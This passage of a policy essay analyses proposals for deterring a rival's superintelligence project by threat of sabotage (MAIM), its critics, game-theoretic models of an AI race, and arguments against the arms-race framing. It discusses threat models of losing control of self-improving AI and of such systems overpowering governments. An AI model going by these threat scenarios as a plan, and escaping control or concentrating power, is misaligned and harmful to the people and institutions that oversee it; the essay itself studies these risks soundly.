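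Edouard Harris also thought officials had changed their minds. In a 2025 comment, he recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction" and even "AGI" in the first report, mostly written in 2023. By 2025, he wrote, entire offices took AGI seriously where he would once have been lucky to find one person who did. He gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would end up running an AGI project and warned that the labs were failing to keep their secrets from China. An official persuaded by him would have come to believe in AGI and in the race with China at the same time.

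## Deterring a rival's superintelligence project by threat of sabotage

The Harris brothers wanted to protect an American superintelligence project from saboteurs. A month before their study came out, *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed keeping all such projects vulnerable to sabotage, to deter any country from racing for superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper. Schmidt had chaired the commission whose 2021 report set out much of the official case for moving fast, and Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

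The idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAIM would hold back superintelligence without requiring either side to trust the other, so an official who thinks China would cheat on any treaty could still support it.

### How the threat is supposed to work

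If China saw the United States getting close to superintelligence, its leaders would have a reason to stop the project whether or not American developers could control the system. A system under American control might give Washington weapons that China couldn't match, perhaps including some that could disable China's nuclear forces. If the developers lost control, the system would endanger everyone, including China. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure either side, because nobody could make the winner keep them.

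The current gap of several months between the two countries' models would not by itself justify such alarm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, says the danger is an "intelligence recursion," its term for recursive self-improvement with no human researchers involved. A country that achieved this first might turn a lead of months into one that its rivals could never close, or lose control of what it had built.

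Governments already have ways to interfere with a rival's project. Frontier AI needs data centers that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A worried state begins with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run to make the model worse. It can then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild attacks gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher ones are needed.

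A government that expects to lose its project this way has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM would become "the default regime" as countries woke up to the danger. They also think governments should help it along, because an unplanned standoff could easily turn violent. They recommend several measures to steady it:

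- Governments should say which projects would provoke them, above all an intelligence recursion, and keep talking about where the lines are.
- They should explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes minor sabotage for the start of a war.
- Companies should build data centers far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people.
- Nobody should protect an AI project so heavily that rivals give up on sabotage and consider war instead.
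- Inspections should gradually take over from spying.

### The rest of the strategy

"Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. It calls for keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, who can't be deterred by threats to data centers because they have none. It also calls for the United States to use AI widely in its economy and armed forces, and to make more chips at home in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. The United States could then compete with China in almost everything except seeking sole control of superintelligence. Mark Beall made a similar distinction when he told Congress that the country was in two different races.

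*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium partly for the usual reason that neither side could tell whether the other had stopped. Some people have proposed pausing once models show dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that discovered a violation could disrupt the rival's project instead of only complaining.

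They also oppose the kind of Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China commission had recommended the previous November, because they doubt that China would let it proceed. A huge government site for building superintelligence would be hard to hide and easy to attack, and Chinese leaders would see it as a bid for domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had similarly argued in December that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive, as advocates of racing assume, then a rival has good reason to fight to prevent it.

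### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, before its rival can finish a project, whereas under MAD it threatens to hit back after an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that four are missing for AI and the other three are uncertain. The table draws mainly on their list.

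| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to produce superintelligence |
| What a rival can observe | Missiles in flight | Chips, buildings and power use, but not easily a new algorithm or a model's abilities |
| How fast the threat develops | A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour | Estimates for a recursion range from days to years |
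| Who can retaliate | Both sides, because some weapons survive a first strike | Unclear for AI attacks, though China and the United States both keep their nuclear weapons |
| What an attack destroys | Cities and armed forces | A training run, a data center or its power supply, all of which the owner can replace |
| Whether the victim knows who did it | Almost always | Often not |
| Whether the weapon could act by itself | Very unlikely | Possible |

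Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these differences but think they matter less than critics suppose. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, which did not depend on retaliation. They hope MAIM will prevent conflict for some years while governments work out something more stable, a more modest goal than MAD's. They also argue that sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can prove who did it.

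This last argument works only for the simplest kind of deterrence, in which a developer may well give up because it expects unexplained failures. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and the rival can't heed that warning without knowing who sent it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast with nuclear weapons mathematically. A state that launches a nuclear first strike gains V if it disarms the enemy, which happens with probability π, and suffers damage D if it fails. If the attempt itself carries a loss of I, striking is worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

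For example, if I = 2, D = 100 and the chance of disarming the enemy is even, the prize must be worth more than 104 to justify an attack. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to cut that chance to one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 920, so secure weapons make waiting the sensible choice.

In the paper's model of the AI race, the loser has no such protection. Waiting is dangerous because the loser can't strike back if the winner controls its AI, and both suffer if the winner loses control.

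That conclusion assumes that advanced AI can overcome nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view that even superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures a nuclear power could take. If he is right, the loser of the race would still have its deterrent and much less reason to sabotage its rival, at least as long as the winner kept control of its AI.

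### When a state would strike

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to weigh. It strikes if

s · p · L > C + r · R

Here s is the chance that sabotage works, p is the chance that the rival project succeeds if nobody interferes, and L is the loss if it succeeds. C is the loss from carrying out the sabotage, r is the chance of retaliation, and R is the loss from retaliation. The left side is the loss that sabotage would prevent on average, and the right side is the loss it would cause the saboteur on average.

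As an illustration, let s = 0.5, L = 100, C = 2, r = 0.4 and R = 20, so that the right side is 2 + 8 = 10. The state strikes at p = 0.3, where the left side is 15, and waits at p = 0.1, where it is 5. The decision changes at p = 0.2.

Two competent analysts could reach estimates of 10% and 30% from the same evidence. If leaders believe the higher figure when the lower one is true, they attack a project they should have left alone, and if they make the opposite mistake, they ignore a serious threat. The rival doesn't know which figure they believe, so it can't tell how close it is to provoking an attack.

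The danger grows with time. Suppose the true chance stays at 10%, but bad intelligence has a one-in-ten chance each month of pushing the estimate above 20%. If each month's error is independent, the chance of at least one such month in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Real errors tend to persist, which would lower this figure, and leaders would probably want more than one alarming report before attacking a nuclear power. But MAIM is supposed to last for years, so leaders would have many chances to misjudge the risk.

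Beliefs about the stakes matter at least as much. If leaders put the harm from losing at 1,000 instead of 100, they strike once p passes 2%. If they also put the harm from retaliation at 1,000, because it might be nuclear, they wait until p passes 80%.

Nobody knows either number well. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states into a preventive war. According to RAND's summary, uncertainty might make an attack more tempting, or it might discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger they can't measure.

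### Whether the threat is credible

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticized the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also thought a rival might rush to finish its superintelligence, which could then protect it from attack. Most of all, they feared that the two sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

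The RAND critics also questioned whether the threat gives a rival any reason to stop. A country loses its project whether it halts the work itself or has it sabotaged. If sabotage works only half the time, the country does better by carrying on.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that never gave up. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, other governments would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja added that bad intelligence and premature attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

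They are partly right, since spies will misjudge foreign labs under any policy. But a government that has prepared to sabotage certain projects and publicly threatened to do so will feel more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has made no threats.

David Abecassis doubted that sabotage would achieve much. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he noted that developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

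Sabotage that only delays a project prevents less of the loss. If it prevents half, the left side of the calculation falls from 15 to 7.5 at p = 0.3, and the state no longer strikes. Abecassis concluded that an effective threat would probably have to include punishment beyond the AI project, which is more likely to lead to war. But people who want more time for safety research might be fairly content if sabotage slowed both projects.

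The country making the threat also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that sabotage was riskier than letting the United States build superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to racing but warn that missiles may be the only threat left if developers learn to keep out spies and hackers.

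### What rivals can see

A government must know how far along a rival's project is to sabotage it at the right moment. Jason Ross Arnold examined this difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Governments can count chips and data centers, but they may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

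Arnold also thought there would be too much to watch. At least a dozen American labs work on frontier models, some at several sites, and one of them could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign spies understood what had happened. A spy who learns how close a lab is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. He feared that each side might decide to attack first because it expected the other to attack on mere suspicion.

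Hendrycks and Khoja again replied that these problems come with any race. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to notice and respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections.

Abecassis had found that reasoning circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI until the rival opened its labs, but he expected countries to resist such blackmail.

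Even a well-informed government would have to decide which step justified an attack. AI is taking over research gradually, so a lab could automate all of it without any step that looked like a sudden change. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. They note that no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. But everyone would recognize an attack on the grid as hostile, whereas training a model is normal business, and a company may not realize that a foreign government sees it as preparation for conquest.

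Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers, both of which spies can observe more easily. But a line there would also prevent much useful AI, and MAIM would start to resemble the compute limits that Gladstone proposed, though enforced by sabotage instead of licenses.

If the lab employees who signed July's statement are right that automated AI research may be close, the United States could well cross MAIM's red line before China does. An American official who endorses MAIM would then be endorsing a rule that gives China grounds to sabotage American labs.

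### Whether the standoff could last

A more basic objection is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Peace can last under MAD because neither side gains by attacking. According to this objection, however, each side always gains by racing under MAIM, because the prize may be so large, even infinite, that no risk of sabotage outweighs it.

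Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends heavily on how much the state values the prize. Suppose that racing gains a state 100 if sabotage fails and loses it 20 if sabotage succeeds, while restraint gains it nothing. Restraint becomes the better choice once the chance of successful sabotage passes 83%. If the prize is 1,000, the threshold is 98%, and if the prize is infinite, sabotage would have to be certain to succeed. The objection is therefore strong for leaders who expect limitless rewards, but leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence should value the prize much less. Hendrycks and Khoja offered no formal answer, but wrote that they didn't believe a state would seek dominance at all costs if it expected the response they describe.

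Other models reach different results because they assume different preferences. RAND has modeled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments weigh the benefits of being first against the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) looks for conditions in which self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium. It describes Katzke and Futerman's view of the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. If they are right, a threat of sabotage could help by making cheating less rewarding. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) treats the contest as a series of moves by the two countries. This suits MAIM better than a model with a single choice, because each rung of the escalation ladder gives the countries another chance to stop.

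Oscar Delaney tried to estimate how likely the predicted standoff is. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which he wrote after the September reply, reduced the argument to three premises, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
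3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these together gives about 25%. Delaney saw reasons to doubt each premise. Many influential people in China are skeptical that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so its government might notice the danger too late. If it noticed in time, it might prefer to keep up by stealing American models. American leaders might keep racing to avoid looking weak.

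Wildeford and Delaney published an earlier version of these doubts in April 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered it. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals, so leaders would have the option ready. They also expected norms to change, as norms around nuclear weapons had, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. These arguments are reasons to raise the estimate for the second premise, but they do little to support the third, because a president who has promised to win the AI race may find it very hard to stop when China demands it.

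A 25% chance falls well short of the "default regime" that Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted, but it is high enough that a government planning to race should prepare for sabotage.

### Official interest and the alternatives of 2026

There is little evidence that officials have taken up the idea. Early in 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither government seemed to be thinking this way yet. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best models. The Center for AI Safety has campaigned for policymakers to adopt the strategy, but Hendrycks runs the center, so this isn't independent support. Military planners may well have secret options for attacking foreign data centers, and their leaders could approve such plans without accepting the rest of MAIM, including limits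 on America's own projects. Trump's 2025 plan aims for "global dominance" in AI, which is close to what rivals would be expected to sabotage under MAIM.

Two of the RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives. Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also watch Chinese AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Both plans fit acceleration with safeguards better than MAIM does, because neither requires the United States to stop short of superintelligence.

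Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. He expected a series of dangerous incidents to begin first, possibly within months, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents fit that forecast. But Amodei's report that AI is now speeding up its own development is evidence against gradual progress. If one country pulled away quickly, its rivals would have the fears described in the MAIM paper, whatever promises anyone had made.

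Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a nuclear power would start a war to stop what looks like harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

MAIM and its alternatives imply conflicting choices about the data centers that American companies are building now. Mazarr would hide, disperse and fortify them. Delaney noted that people who want MAIM to work should prefer remote sites and less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that foreign governments can see what is happening and interfere without killing many people. It would be hard to persuade officials trying to stop China from stealing American models to accept this.

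## Security scholars who reject the arms race framing

Several security scholars dispute the assumption that the United States and China are in an AI race or soon will be. Trump's goal of winning the race and the MAIM proposal for keeping it from ending in disaster both rest on that assumption. Some of these scholars say the competition over AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. Others say that the first country to invent a technology seldom gains the most from it, that nobody has shown China to be racing toward superintelligence, or that such a race would harm even the winner.

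### Military spending and the definition of an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon. He cited a 2018 article by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz for this comparison. He also quoted the scholar Heather Roff, who wrote that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries."

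Scharre then compared AI spending with a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as a rivalry that makes two countries' military budgets grow abnormally fast. Budgets normally grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in an arms race such as the one between the British and German navies before the First World War. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" among armed forces to learn to use the technology.

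These figures show that AI wasn't driving up military budgets, but they show little else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is 31% a year before inflation, which would easily pass Wallace's test if he had meant it for a single technology. The $800 million is also less than a sixth of the estimate for 2020, so the totals depend heavily on what people count as AI. And since private companies pay for most frontier AI, a government could race by relying on them, without spending much itself.

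Scharre accepted that the rivalry was dangerous, but he called it a security dilemma. In a 2019 article, summarized in CNAS (2019), he had written that the real danger was countries deploying unsafe AI because they believed they were in a race. His later article gave the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, as an example of what haste can do. While developing the aircraft, the Pentagon carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

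The example supports his worry about haste better than his worry about the word "race." The Osprey's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to build a better aircraft. Officials would still have deadlines if they stopped talking about an arms race.

Scharre wanted the Pentagon to test its AI more thoroughly, and he wrote that the United States should shape the competition instead of withdrawing from it. He therefore supports acceleration with safeguards, but he gives the safeguards more weight than Hegseth does. He told TIME that his concern about accidents was a minority view among national security people, because they tend "to prioritize staying ahead of competitors." This is his impression, but he has worked among them for years and has no obvious reason to understate how many share his concern.

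### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Trump's AI Action Plan compared the AI race with the space race, which had a clear finish line on the Moon. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) replied in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such endpoint, so a country that gets ahead has only a temporary lead in a continuing competition.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from history against the arms race framing. According to Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding disputes the theory that great powers rise by dominating a few leading industries, and thinks they rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* describes the older theory as a sprint and Ding's as a marathon.

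Jeffrey Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, draws on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain gained less from its cotton mills than from its many mechanics, who could build and adapt machines for different industries. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and standard parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s Japan pulled ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding thinks Japan failed to do so because American businesses made wider use of computers and American universities trained more people to program them. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he told Wang that he had therefore concentrated on the institutions that educate and train people.

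If AI follows this pattern, the United States could slow frontier research for some months without losing much long-term power, as long as businesses and agencies kept adopting existing models. Ding argued in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at it.

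Officials who want to move fast can also use Ding's theory. It supports their complaints about slow adoption, but not their belief that the first country to build the most powerful model wins. Transformer describes China's national AI plan as mainly an effort to spread AI through industry, so China may be competing hard in the contest that Ding thinks matters most.

The main weakness of Ding's theory is that its evidence comes from technologies that people had to install, adapt and learn to use. This took decades and favored countries with many ordinary engineers. AI that could do the engineers' work might spread much faster, and a country with few engineers might no longer be at a disadvantage. The theory also explains long-term economic power, which doesn't help a general judge what a rival could do with a better model next year.

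Arbel and Tokson think a lead in models would be short because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed rivals that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. On this evidence, the American lead in chips should last longer than any lead in models.

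### China's aims and the missile gap

In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI was "a fiction" from the start, and that much of it still is. He found that the strong version of the story came almost entirely from people in the West, and that the real race to AGI was mostly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

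A Transformer article based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote traces how American companies used the arms race story. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

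This history is a good reason to check what companies say about China, though they can still be right when they have something to sell. The critics also have interests to declare. Transformer discloses that its main funder paid for work at two of the research centers that, by Transformer's account, helped persuade the Biden administration that AGI was a race.

Calling the race "fiction" also goes further than the evidence supports. China's published plans contain little about superintelligence, but a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would leave it out. The document that quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons, which is at least a small step toward nuclear-style secrecy. The critics have shown only that a Chinese race to superintelligence is unproven.

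Americans have overestimated a rival before. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'" warns that fears of falling behind in nuclear weapons were sometimes overblown, and that such fears can lead a country into a buildup that doesn't suit its situation. The best-known case is the "missile gap," when Americans feared they were behind the Soviet Union but were actually ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American politicians and some intelligence officers warned that it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after new satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

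The debate over China and AI closely resembles the missile gap debate in some ways. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the other services did, much as AI companies now warn about China while asking for contracts and lighter regulation. But the missile gap was a mistake about numbers, which photographs could correct. Few American officials today claim that China has the better models. The current dispute is over what China intends to build, which satellite photographs cannot show.

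In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to see a rival's actions as more hostile and better planned than they are, and to assume that the rival knows their own intentions are peaceful. He also compared how conflicts get worse when an aggressive state sees weakness and pushes harder, and when a frightened state sees a threat and arms itself. Other states should stand firm against the first and reassure the second, but leaders often can't tell which kind they face, and the wrong policy can be disastrous.

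If China is acting out of fear, talk of a race could start one. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition," a belief that comes true because people act on it. *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a Computer Weekly article, describes essays in which a group of British experts make the same criticism.

The evidence that this is happening is weak. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said Trump's plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is plausible, but it is a single remark, and a Chinese official who opposed such rules could have found other excuses. The missile gap is a somewhat better example. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s even though the gap had turned out to be imaginary, and many historians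 think the growing American advantage was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### Why a race could harm the winner

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, accepts the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. It derives three dangers from these assumptions.

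The first is war, since a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, and each undermines the case for racing:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but a project that needs enormous data centers is hard to hide.
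- The rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security helps less than one would hope, because China keeps up if its spies can get into the project and has more reason to attack the project if they can't.

The second danger is loss of control. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for any other country's AI to keep pace, and such rapid improvement would leave its developers the least time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that a race meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States. A system that could overpower China could also overpower Congress and the courts, which would make it much easier for the few people in charge of the system to seize power.

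The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, such as the members of the U.S.-China commission who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but most officials don't hold both. Katzke and Futerman themselves observed in December 2024 that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

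Such officials must answer Ding's argument instead. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a lead of a few months is worth little, and if they arrive suddenly, the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* apply. The case for racing is strongest between these extremes, where a lead is large enough to matter in a conflict but too small to provoke an attack or cause developers to lose control of their AI.

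*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competing teams that choose how careful to be, knowing that care will slow them down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* summarizes the main results. The temptation to neglect safety is greatest when the rivals are nearly level, because a team that is slightly behind can take the lead by being a little less careful. Catastrophe also becomes more likely when the teams know too much about each other's progress. This complicates the usual advice that rivals should be more open, since it may be safer for them to reveal whether they are keeping an agreement than how close they are to a breakthrough.

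### How the estimated risk changes the game

Whether two governments can avoid a race depends partly on how dangerous they think it is. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, now between countries instead of labs, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

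Now suppose that racing could cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 20, and that the chance is 10% if one races and 12.5% if both do. Each country's expected loss is then 2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Racing alone now yields 2, less than the 3 from holding back together. But a country that holds back while the other races gets −2, less than the −1.5 it would get by racing too. Each government therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Both racing and both holding back are equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether each government is confident enough that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

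The table shows the results at other levels of risk, with the chance of catastrophe still a quarter higher when both countries race. The payoff is always 3 when both hold back.

| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | Racing alone | Holding back while the other races | Both racing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| 3% | 3.4 | −0.6 | 0.25 | Race |
| 6% | 2.8 | −1.2 | −0.5 | Hold back if at least 78% sure that the other will |
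| 10% | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | Hold back if at least 33% sure that the other will |
| 25% | −1 | −5 | −5.25 | Hold back |

The prisoner's dilemma returns when the chance of catastrophe falls below 5%, because a country that races alone then has an expected loss smaller than the 1 point it gains over mutual restraint. Above 20%, a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Both thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it meant a loss of 200 points instead of 20, the prisoner's dilemma would return only below 0.5%.

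Two governments with different estimates of the risk can end up racing even if one is quite worried. If Washington put the risk at 10% and Beijing at 3%, Beijing would race regardless, so Washington would do better to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses a fuller model in which one country is also ahead. In one case, the leader would pause but the laggard would keep racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

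Katzke and Futerman argue that neither side needs to be anywhere near certain of the other's restraint. With the payoffs in their example, a government should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. But elsewhere they imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence unless it becomes more than 90% sure that China will hold back. The assurance a government needs therefore depends heavily on how much it fears coming second.

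### The case that a race exists

Many people who believe in the race find this fear reasonable. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that countries will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat and loss of sovereignty worse. In the example with a 10% risk, suppose a government values coming second at −18 instead of 0 and nothing else changes. Racing alone is still worth less to it than mutual restraint, so this still isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But the government would now need to be 95% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, up from 33%. An agreement would still be worth having, but few rivals trust each other that much.

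Others point to China's military purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have collected thousands of public notices in which the Chinese military asks for or buys AI systems. These notices are good evidence of a military competition, which Scharre never denied, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, since an army can want better drones and faster analysis without wanting a machine smarter than its leaders.

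Cyber operations are the best example of a short lead that could matter. According to Rodriguez, Scharre himself expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyber operations, because they take place entirely on computers and already move at machine speed. A spy agency whose models found software flaws six months before its rival's did could get into many of the rival's networks and leave hidden ways back in, which might still work after the rival caught up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead could disarm China, since many of its nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, but the lead could still be well worth having.

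The most serious reply is that automated AI research could turn a short lead into a large one. If capability doubles every three months, a country six months ahead has systems four times as capable as its rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six months make them 64 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson answered in May 2026 that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, that power and hardware would become bottlenecks, and that a rival would start catching up once its own AI began to improve itself. Amodei reported in September that AI was speeding up its own development. His report doesn't show how long this will last, but it makes a large, sudden lead harder to dismiss. It also makes loss of control harder to dismiss, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman gave.

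Aschenbrenner, whose essays had impressed many officials, proposed a way to deal with that danger. He wanted the United States to race so that it could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety when the time came, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States finish, and would then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. The plan also assumes, they argue, that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Trump's refusal in September to give up any of the lead he boasted of supports that doubt.

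Scholars can also believe a race is under way and still favor restraint. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and argues for arms control. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but wants the United States to keep competing. To identify officials who favor restraint, asking how they weigh losing control of AI against losing to China is more useful than asking whether they call the competition a race.

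## How security practitioners weigh loss of control against losing to China

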